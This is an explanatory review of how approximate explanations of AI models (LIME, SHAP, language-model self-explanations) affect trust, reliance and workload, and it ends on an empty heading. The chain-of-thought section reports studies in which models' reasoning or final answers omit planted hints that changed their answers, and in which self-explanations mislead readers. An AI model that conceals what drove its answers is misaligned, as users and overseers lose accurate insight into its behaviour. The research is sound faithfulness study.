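# How approximate explanations of AI models affect users' trust, confidence and mental workload

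## What are approximate explanations, and how are trust, reliance and workload measured?

Many AI systems show an explanation next to their output. A program that screens loan applications may list the entries that counted most against an applicant, and a chatbot may add a paragraph of reasons to its answer. These are called post-hoc explanations because a separate step usually produces them after engineers have built the model or after the model has answered. An explanation's fidelity is how closely it matches what the model actually does. Fidelity is seldom complete, because people need an explanation short enough to read and most models are far too large to describe fully in that space. Researchers in human-computer interaction have run many experiments on how such approximate explanations affect whether people follow advice they should reject, how confident they become, how much effort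 they spend, and how they cope when a new version replaces the model.

In a typical experiment of this kind, reported in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants read a review, gave an answer and then saw the AI's verdict. For half of them, the screen also highlighted words in the review to show how strongly each had pushed the AI towards "genuine" or "fake". Participants could then keep or change their answer. This kind of highlighting is a feature attribution, an explanation that scores each input feature (here, each word) for its contribution to one prediction.

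Some models need no such addition. A linear model computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so anyone who has the weights has the model, and a reader can trace a small decision tree by hand from the first question to the answer. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, a survey of 97 user studies, call these white-box models. They set them against black boxes, which either keep their parameters hidden or are too complex for a person to follow. Neural networks are black boxes in this sense, and so are random forests, which pool the votes of many decision trees. The reader of a white box looks at the model itself. The reader of a post-hoc explanation looks at a second object, which may be wrong about the first. (White boxes are only as readable as they are small: nobody can take in a tree with ten thousand branches.)

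Explanations also differ in how much they cover. The highlighted words are a local explanation because they explain one prediction about one review. A global explanation covers the whole model. Examples are a list of the words that matter most across all reviews and the weights of a linear model. Generalising from a local explanation is risky, because a word that counted heavily in one review may count for little in the next. Feature attributions are the most common type in the survey by Rong and colleagues, and most of them are local. Other studies show people similar past cases, or counterfactuals, which are changes to the input that would have produced a different answer.

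### Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour

Schemmer and colleagues define trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. The definition comes from Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review of how people use automated systems. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. Reliance is how often a person follows the system's advice, which an observer can count directly.

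Trust and reliance are related, and Lee and See thought that trust guides reliance above all when a system is too complex for anyone to understand completely. But either can occur without the other. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but still takes the adviser's advice because it is the best option available. The same client might trust another adviser in general but reject one particular recommendation. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. Many of the studies that Rong and colleagues surveyed measure "observed trust", which is the rate at which users agree with the model, so a paper that reports higher trust may have measured only agreement.

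Overreliance means following the system's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting the advice when it is right. Lee and See's corresponding terms, "misuse" and "disuse", are somewhat broader. Trust is an attitude, and it is calibrated when it is high where the system is accurate and low where it is not. Researchers therefore can't judge calibration from a trust score without comparing it with the system's accuracy.

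### The usual experiment

Researchers often measure reliance by having participants give their own answer, see advice, and then give a final answer. Psychologists developed this sequence for studies of human advisers, and AI researchers adopted it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found the sequence in 20 of them. Researchers vary whether the advice comes with an explanation, and each participant sees either one version (a between-subjects design) or all of them (a within-subjects design).

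The first answer matters because agreement has two sources. A participant who ends up with the AI's answer may have taken the advice, or may have thought the same all along. Schemmer and colleagues therefore count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ, and they compute two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
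- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

In the hotel-review experiment, highlighting raised the first ratio from about 30% to 39%, which was borderline significant (p = 0.05). The second ratio fell from 72% to 69%, a change that could be due to chance. So participants who saw highlighted words accepted more good advice, without a detectable rise in the bad advice they accepted.

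The design has drawbacks. People may cling to their first answer, and outside the laboratory they often see the AI's recommendation together with the case. Some researchers therefore prefer a concurrent design, which shows the task and advice together but doesn't record what the person would have answered alone. The mix of cases is also artificial. The model in the hotel-review study was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues picked the 16 reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. This gave them enough errors to study, but it also meant that participants got much worse advice than the model would normally give. Most participants in this field are also not experts in the task. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI.

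### Why agreement is not enough

The counts can be incomplete. In an invented example, a user makes 100 decisions, each between two options, and the AI is right in 70 of them. A user who rejects a wrong answer therefore gives the right one.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed (of 70) | 56 | 65 |
| Wrong answers followed (of 30) | 12 | 20 |
| Agreement with the AI | 68% | 85% |
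| Accuracy of final decisions | 74% | 75% |
| Underreliance (right answers rejected) | 20% | 7% |
| Overreliance (wrong answers followed) | 40% | 67% |

Without explanations, the user is correct 56 times by following the AI and 18 times by refusing, for a total of 74. With explanations, the user is correct 65 times by following and 10 times by refusing, for a total of 75. The user has followed 17 more answers, nine of them right and eight wrong, for a net gain of one correct decision. A designer who looked only at agreement would see a rise of 17 points and might call it a success. Whether it is an improvement depends on how much harm the errors do. If the task is to spot tumours and the AI's mistakes are mostly missed tumours, following eight more wrong answers could do more harm than following nine more right ones does good.

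Agreement is a poor measure of calibration because users with the same agreement rate can behave very differently. Suppose an AI is right in 70 of 100 cases and a user agrees with it in 68. A perfectly discerning user would follow 68 right answers, refuse all 30 wrong ones, and score 98%. The least discerning user would follow all 30 wrong answers and 38 right ones, and score 38%. Schoeffer and colleagues derive the general rule. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, with *p* above one half, and *A* the agreement rate. When *A* is between 1 − *p* and *p*, the accuracy of the final decisions can fall anywhere from *A* − (1 − *p*) to *A* + (1 − *p*). When *A* is above *p*, the range narrows and agreement sets a minimum for overreliance. Someone who follows 85 answers when only 70 are right must follow at least 15 of the 30 wrong ones, so overreliance is at least 50%.

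Accuracy alone is no better a guide. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine users of a 70%-accurate AI who at first agree with it 50% of the time and are themselves right 50% of the time. Two kinds of explanation each raise the users' accuracy to 60%. The first lowers agreement to 30%, and every AI answer the users still follow is right. The second raises agreement to 90%, but every AI answer they still reject is right, so they catch none of the AI's mistakes.

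Researchers have to split the trials by whether the AI was right, and recent studies do. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that combines several kinds of data, found that written explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode the AI 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations affected how often participants followed the AI by about the same amount whether its advice was right or wrong, and the paper warns against taking the higher score to mean that participants got better at detecting errors.

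Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make an objection that applies to all of these counts: the usual definitions assess decisions by their outcomes, although people can act only on what they know at the time. If a user is worse at the task than the AI and cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones, the best policy is to follow it every time. Suppose this makes the user right in 70 cases out of 100. The usual count still puts overreliance at 100%, because the user followed the AI in all 30 cases where it was wrong.

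Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case, the same advice and the person's first answer, and draws the right conclusions from them. They divide people's shortfall from this ideal into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. People who misjudge the AI's general quality may only need to be told its accuracy rate, while people who follow it in the wrong cases need some way to tell which cases those are.

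Under this framework, a post-hoc explanation would never change an ideal decision-maker's choice, because it adds nothing that they could not already extract from the case and the advice. If explanations help real people, it is because real people miss some of that information. Most experiments still report the conventional rates, which are useful for comparing how the same people or similar groups behave with and without an explanation.

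### Mental workload

Reading an explanation takes effort, and people may skip one that takes too much. *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) uses "workload" for the perceived burden on a person of accomplishing a task. The concept comes from aviation, where engineers wanted to know whether operating a cockpit was too demanding for a pilot. Papers on explanations often use "cognitive load" to mean the same thing, though that term comes from educational psychology. Psychologists in that field distinguish intrinsic load, which comes from the difficulty of the material, from extraneous load, which comes from how it is presented. For example, the difficulty of judging a suspicious hotel review is intrinsic, and highlighting the review in confusing colours would add extraneous load.

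The standard instrument for measuring workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. People fill it in after finishing a task. It has six scales, each running from 0 to 100 in steps of five. The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) groups them into demands the task places on the person (mental, physical and temporal, meaning time pressure) and aspects of how the person interacts with the task (effort, frustration and performance). Higher scores always mean more workload, so people who feel they did badly score high on the performance scale.

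In the original procedure, described in NASA's manual, the overall score is a weighted average of the six ratings. Most researchers now leave out the weights because, as Kuo and colleagues report, weighting takes time and its benefit is unclear. The overall score can hide as much as an agreement rate does. If an explanation makes a task more mentally demanding but less frustrating, the two changes may cancel out, so the separate ratings are worth reading. Nearly a tenth of the papers at CHI 2024, the main conference on human-computer interaction, used the questionnaire. Studies of explanations have measured workload less often. Rong and colleagues list only about half a dozen that did among their 97.

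Other measures can track workload during the task, which a questionnaire given afterwards cannot do. Response time is easy to record for every decision, and one study in that survey timed how long participants took to memorise an explanation. But a long response time may reflect either careful checking or confusion, and a person may be working hard to keep their error rate low. Some researchers add a secondary task, such as pressing a key when a tone sounds. Slower key presses suggest that the main task leaves little mental capacity free, although the extra task also adds to the load. Researchers can also record heart activity, eye movements, pupil size and brain signals continuously while the person works. Kuo and colleagues note that researchers do not agree on which of these signals is most reliable, and that recording them requires equipment such as eye-trackers or EEG headsets.

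### What people report and what they do

Trust questionnaires, confidence ratings and the NASA-TLX are self-reports. "Intended reliance" is also a self-report. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compared a dashboard with a chatbot for industrial decisions, measured it as participants' stated willingness to use the system for later tasks. Agreement, switching, accuracy and response time measure behaviour.

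Trust questionnaires and measures of how much people rely on an AI often give different results. In the hotel-review experiment, participants rated their trust in the AI at 4.45 out of 7 without highlighting and 4.40 with it, while their adoption of correct advice rose by nine percentage points, an effect that a questionnaire alone would not have shown. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people who trusted the system more followed it more, but trust ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how much they followed it.

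Part of the reason is that a questionnaire covers the system as a whole, while a decision concerns one case, in which the person may be in a hurry or have no better idea. Convenience also matters. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students complained of the AI's invented facts and weak mathematics but still relied on it heavily, while social barriers kept them from human experts they trusted more. The study used interviews and think-aloud sessions, so its evidence on reliance is partly self-reported.

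The widest gap between reported trust and reliance comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), which measured both. Undergraduates discussed five reasoning questions with a language model and saw the correct answer after each conversation. In one group, the model argued for the wrong answer on the first four questions. On the fifth, it still persuaded 61% of participants to abandon their own answer, compared with the roughly 40% the researchers expected to switch by chance. When asked afterwards how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, the same group averaged 2.5 on a scale of 1 to 7. For the fifth conversation, the researchers had chosen a question each participant was especially unsure about, and people with little confidence in their own answer may accept one from an adviser they rate poorly.

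## How can an explanation differ from the model it describes?

A feature attribution usually comes from a second, smaller model that imitates the original model. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) call it a proxy or surrogate in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. People can understand a surrogate because it leaves things out, and what it leaves out depends on the method used to build it. LIME and SHAP are two of the best-known methods.

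### LIME fits a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It needs only a model's outputs, so it works on any classifier. To explain how a model classified a text, LIME goes through these steps:

1. Represent the text as a list of words, each present or absent, whatever the model itself uses internally.
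2. Make thousands of variants of the text by deleting words at random.
3. Run the model on every variant and record the outputs.
4. Weight each variant by its nearness to the original, so that a text missing two words counts for more than a text missing twenty.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, using no more than a fixed number of words. The weights of this linear model are the explanation.

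Formally, LIME chooses the simple model *g* that minimises

L(*f*, *g*, πₓ) + Ω(*g*)

where *f* is the original model, πₓ measures nearness to the case *x*, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The first term measures how badly *g* imitates *f*:

L = Σ πₓ(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

The sum runs over the variants *z*, and *z*′ lists which words remain in each. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty to zero for explanations within the word limit and to infinity for those over it. Someone also has to choose how fast the weights fall with distance, and a different choice can give a different explanation of the same prediction.

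Even a rough approximation of a model can be informative. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of test posts it had not seen. LIME's explanation of one prediction revealed a flaw that the accuracy score did not show. It gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

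LIME's linear model adds up separate effects, so it cannot express that one word matters only when another is present. If the original model is highly non-linear even near the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge. The choice of parts also limits what LIME can explain. For images, LIME hides and reveals patches, and no set of patches can explain a model that labels a photograph "retro" because the whole picture is sepia. Like any local explanation, LIME's does not show how the model behaves on very different cases.

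### SHAP divides the output among the features

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) starts from a rule in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players. The "winnings" are the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output. Imagine revealing the features to the model one at a time and noting how far the output moves when feature *i* arrives. The Shapley value of *i* is the average of that movement over every possible order:

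φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(S ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features that excludes *i*, and *v*(S) is the model's output when it is given only the features in S. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee show that only one set of additive scores has all three of these properties: the scores add up exactly to the model's output, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes to depend on it more. LIME's usual settings can violate the first and third properties.

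*v*(S) is hard to calculate because most models cannot run with inputs missing. SHAP fills the gaps with values from other cases and averages the model's outputs. Ideally, the filled-in values would be plausible given the known ones, but it is hard to estimate which values are plausible. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) points out that some software, including SHAP's, ignores dependencies between features by default. The software may then run the model on a 20-year-old applicant with 30 years of employment, and the output for this impossible applicant affects the scores of real applicants.

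The scores also depend on the average. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's score is its weight times the difference between its value and the average. An applicant with an average salary therefore gets a salary score of zero, however heavily the model weighs salary. The number of sets of features doubles with each added feature and passes a million at twenty features, so software usually estimates the scores from a sample.

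### Two different models can have the same explanation

Suppose a bank is choosing between two models for approving loans. Model A approves only applicants who have both a steady income and collateral. Model B approves anyone who has either. Each model approves an applicant who has both, and the bank computes Shapley values for this applicant against a baseline applicant who has neither.

Two features can be added in only two orders. In model A, the output changes from 0 to 1 when the second feature is added, whichever it is. In model B, it changes when the first is added. Each feature is first in one order and second in the other, so its average contribution is one half in both models.

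| Steady income | Collateral | Model A | Model B | Sum of the Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| No | Yes | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The explanations for models A and B are identical, and the scores in each add up correctly to the output. But if the applicant loses their job, model A will refuse the loan and model B will still approve it, a difference nobody could predict from the scores.

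LIME does somewhat better here. If it uses all four rows and halves a row's weight for each missing feature, it gives each feature a weight of 2/3 in model A and 1/3 in model B. But a reader who sees only one of these charts would still see two equal bars, with nothing to show whether the model combines the features with "and" or "or".

One remedy is to score pairs of features as well. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes such explanations for text, which can show that a name in a claim matters because the same name appears in the evidence. In the loan example, the effect of having both features, minus the separate effects of each, is +1 in model A and −1 in model B. Scoring pairs gives users more to read, since twenty features make 190 pairs.

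### A short list loses more

Many interfaces show only the top two or three feature scores, because few people want to read twenty. Suppose a credit model's average output is 0.50 and its output for one applicant is 0.58. Three features have Shapley values of +0.12, +0.10 and +0.08, and eleven others have −0.02 each. All fourteen values add up to +0.08, the difference between the applicant's output and the average. An interface that shows only the top three leaves out the other eleven, which total −0.22. The three it shows are all favourable and add up to +0.30, so the applicant looks much safer than the model rated them.

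When LIME is limited to a few words, it selects them and then refits their weights to try to imitate the model as closely as possible with those words alone. Cutting a SHAP list to its top three values involves no refitting, so those values are still only part of a longer sum.

A short list of features can also leave out one that someone urgently wants to know about. If an applicant's sex is the fourth most important feature, a list of the top three doesn't show that the model used it. If two columns in the data carry nearly the same information and the model draws on both, their importance is split between them, and both may rank too low to make the list.

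### Measuring fidelity

Fidelity doesn't depend on whether the model is right. It also differs from plausibility, which Sun defines as how coherent and understandable an explanation appears to people. For example, the word "Posting" was the model's actual reason for classifying a post as atheist, but it was an implausible one. An explanation can also be fluent and sensible but wrong about the model.

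Afroogh and colleagues argue against using surrogates at all, because their fidelity is seldom complete. They reason that if a surrogate matched the model perfectly and people could understand it, the model would no longer be a black box and would need no surrogate. So every surrogate in use is "either unfaithful, or its faithfulness is unknown". They would rather have experts verify the outputs of AI systems than explain them. But their argument rules out only a surrogate that matches the model perfectly in every case. A loan officer needs the surrogate to match the model for the applicant at hand and similar applicants, which can be tested.

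The most direct test of a surrogate's fidelity compares its outputs with the model's on cases near the one being explained. In the loan example, the Shapley scores match both models exactly in two rows of the table and are off by a half in the other two. Someone who checked only the applicant's row would report perfect fidelity, so a fidelity figure means little unless readers know which cases were checked. LIME can estimate fidelity from the variants it has already made, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing that estimate to the user.

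Another common test deletes the features with the highest scores and measures how much the output changes. If it barely changes, the explanation overstated their importance. But deleting features can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change because the input is unusual rather than because the features are missing. Researchers can instead retrain the model without those features, though that is often impractical and yields a different model. A third approach, simulatability, tests whether the explanation helps someone predict the model's output on related cases.

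*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares faithfulness metrics for tabular data. It starts from the premise that having so many metrics to choose from leaves users unsure how to proceed.

### How often do explanation methods disagree?

If several methods explained a prediction the same way, that might reassure a user who had no time to measure fidelity. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) examined how often methods agree. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees counted it as disagreement when explanations had different top features, ranked features in a different order, or gave the same feature opposite signs. One had seen bankruptcy count towards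 a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. Almost none compared the features' scores directly, because the methods use different scales.

Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to models trained on four datasets. Two were LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works on any model. The other four use gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each input. One of the models was a neural network that predicted risk scores for criminal defendants from seven features. 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked those features in partly opposite orders for at least some defendants. The methods disagreed more on news articles, where most pairs placed fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words at the same rank.

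Some pairs of explanation methods did agree. On photographs, the rankings from LIME and KernelSHAP had a correlation of 0.90, while those from two gradient methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, had a correlation of 0.001. LIME and KernelSHAP scored large patches of each picture and the gradient methods scored single pixels, which may explain much of the difference. Measures that give credit for near misses in rank also showed somewhat less disagreement.

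Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. If a model approves everyone who earns over £30,000, a tiny change to an income of £90,000 has no effect, so a gradient method gives income a score of zero. Removing the income may change the decision, so SHAP can give it a high score. The first score measures the effect of a small change and the second measures the effect of removing the income, but a bar chart labelled "importance" doesn't show which of these it measures. Agreement between two methods doesn't prove that they describe the model accurately, because methods that add up separate effects will miss the same interactions between inputs.

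To study how practitioners choose between conflicting explanations, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of them from the first group, pairs of explanations that disagreed strongly. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was on offer and Gradient times Input only 7.0% of the time. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently it had appeared, and nearly another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Relying on intuition is worrying, because someone who keeps only the explanations that match their expectations will never find a case like "Posting". Of the 14 who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear method, and two proposed measures such as fidelity. The sample was small and the researchers deliberately picked conflicting pairs,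 but no common practice emerged.

Counterfactual explanations can also disagree with one another. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024), which draws on about 92,000 explanations, found so much disagreement that a malicious provider could pick an explanation to include or exclude a chosen feature. For example, a bank could in principle leave an embarrassing factor out of every refusal letter without stating anything false.

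*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more. This might reduce users' confusion, but when a developer has trained a model to produce agreement, that agreement is weaker evidence that any of the explanations is faithful.

### Reasons that language models give for their own answers

A language model can explain its answers in prose. If a user asks for reasons after the answer, the explanation is post hoc. Many models instead write out their reasoning before answering. This chain of thought is not strictly post hoc, because it can affect the answer. Researchers usually call the fidelity of both kinds of text "faithfulness". LIME fits its surrogate to the model's recorded outputs, but a language model's explanation is normally not checked against recorded outputs, since the model generates it in the same way as any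 other text.

The standard test of faithfulness uses a planted hint. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours option B. They keep the cases in which the model switches to B and check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the early results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that such hints changed models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut short or corrupted the reasoning of Claude models and found that how much the reasoning affected the answer varied a good deal by task. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

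Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a hint in the text changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relation to model size. The figures also depend heavily on the method used to classify the reasoning. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge and, for comparison, a keyword search that passed unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

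| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

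For example, the keyword search counted any mention of the professor, while the judge had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the professor's view. The wording of the hints also affects the score. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, compared with 39% in the earlier study, and Young thinks this is partly because the hints were more explicit.

Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer shown to the user. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young takes this to suggest that the models suppress the information. A simpler possibility is that the prompt required the models to select exactly one answer, and a short reply has little room for anything else. Either way, someone who read only the final answers would usually not have learned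 about the hint.

Omissions also occur without planted hints, which are artificial. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used naturally worded questions and found that some reasoning concealed systematic biases and some took plainly illogical shortcuts. Models trained to reason at length did better than others but still showed both faults.

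*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer, and warns that a text can mention a hint that had no influence. A chain of thought, like a short list of features, leaves out most of the model's computation, so an omission shows that the explanation is incomplete but doesn't show whether the rest is false. Tests borrowed from feature attribution may not settle this, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) considers deletion tests unsuitable for self-explanations. It also notes that asking a model for an explanation can make its answers less accurate, in which case the request has changed the behaviour it was meant to explain.

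### Do self-explanations help anyone predict the model?

Several recent studies therefore use simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets a reader predict the model's behavior. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which uses it as a training target, gives the example of a model that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". The policy is poor, but an accurate statement of it would be a very useful explanation, because a reader could predict which harmless requests the model would refuse and which dangerous ones it would answer.

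Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied the idea to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They doubt that hint tests will stay useful, because newer models fall for planted hints less often and so leave less to measure. Each model answered yes-or-no questions drawn from real datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted what it would answer for a similar case that differed in at most two features. They did this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

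(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the score is 10/30, or 33%.

Every model's explanations helped the predictors, which were language models. The models' scores ranged from 11% to 37%, which corresponds to accuracy gains of roughly 4 to 11 percentage points. Scores were much lower for moral dilemmas (6%) than for diabetes diagnosis (43%). *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also used human participants, and Mayne and colleagues describe those results as positive too.

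Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the related case wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved, though a reader who believed the stated principle would have expected it to drive on again.

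Mayne and colleagues tested whether models know something about themselves that an outsider does not. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Scores fell in every family, by between 1.7 and 4.3 points, and they see this as evidence of self-knowledge. However, GPT-5 models' own explanations scored 35.9% and the substitutes scored 31.7%, so most of the benefit came from information that another capable model could supply.

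*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found no sign of such self-knowledge. The researchers trained each of two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its own behaviour, and also trained it on the same kind of data about the other model. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The two studies used different tasks and models of different sizes, so their results do not flatly contradict each other.

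Karvonen and colleagues also studied a harder case, surprising behaviour in response to real users' prompts. In one example, the model Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code that generates random numbers and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30 attempts. An explanation of the mistake would have to mention the names, and few readers would think to ask about them. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help another AI predict the effects of such changes. The researchers then trained models to explain their own behaviour. On new cases, these explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

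## Do people trust a model more when its explanation is wrong or empty?

Most people who read an explanation never see the model behind it, so they have to judge the explanation by how it looks. To study how this affects trust, researchers keep the AI's advice the same and change the explanation. They have shown people explanations with no content, used explanations from the wrong case, highlighted words at random, and left out the features a reader would object to.

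Three claims about the results are easy to confuse: that any explanation raises trust, that a plausible explanation raises it more, and that a visibly bad explanation lowers it. Each needs its own comparison. For example, an experiment that only compares good explanations with bad ones cannot show whether either raises trust compared with no explanation. The evidence is strongest for the claim that visibly bad explanations lower trust, and weakest for the claim that any explanation raises it.

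### Does any explanation raise trust?

The idea that people will accept any reason comes from an experiment that Langer and colleagues published in 1978. A researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without being given a reason, and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019, *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*). An explanation like this is called placebic because it has the form of a reason but no content. But Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, point out that an informative reason did work better than an empty one when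 agreeing was more inconvenient.

Eiband and colleagues looked for the same effect in a nutrition app. They asked 30 people to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten participants saw no explanations. Ten saw placebic ones, such as a request for age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account". The other ten saw real explanations, which described how the app used those details to calculate calorie needs and how certain each recommendation was.

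Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine in the placebic group and all ten in the real-explanation group. Nobody without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did. The groups were too small for significance tests, and all the participants had a background in IT. The placebic text also promised people that they would "reach the best result with the recommendation", so it was not quite empty. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that promise.

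In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), participants saw the input features, SHAP scores and performance metrics for a model and judged how large its errors were. Some also read a paragraph a language model had written to explain the case, and others read one written for a different case. Accuracy was 45.0% without a paragraph, 47.9% with the right one and 45.8% with the wrong one, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Average confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.95 with the right paragraph, a reliable increase, and to 3.90 with the wrong one, which was borderline (p = .051). So a paragraph about the wrong case may have made people nearly as confident as one about the right case, though confidence is not the same as trust in the system.

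Papenmeier and colleagues ran a larger test of trust itself, with valid data from 286 participants. Each person labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled them again with a classifier's predictions on screen. Of the three classifiers used, one was right on 97% of tweets, another on 76%, and the third on 3% because the researchers had trained it on reversed labels. Some participants saw no highlighting. Others saw highlights on either the four words in each tweet that had most affected the prediction or four words picked at random.

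The researchers checked that the two kinds of highlighting differed in fidelity. When they gave a classifier only a tweet's four most decisive words, it made the same prediction as for the full tweet at least 97% of the time. With four random words, it did so between 72% and 77% of the time.

| Classifier's accuracy | Highlighted words | Average trust score | Right answers changed to the classifier's wrong answer (share of opportunities) |
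|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 97% | Decisive | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 76% | Decisive | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |
| 3% | Decisive | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 7% |

Neither kind of highlighting raised the trust score for any classifier. Accuracy mattered much more. Every version of the 97% classifier scored higher than every version of the 76% one, which scored higher than every version of the 3% one. People also rated the 3% classifier as much less predictable than the 97% one, although it always gave the opposite answer to the 97% classifier and so was exactly as predictable.

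### Explanations that look wrong

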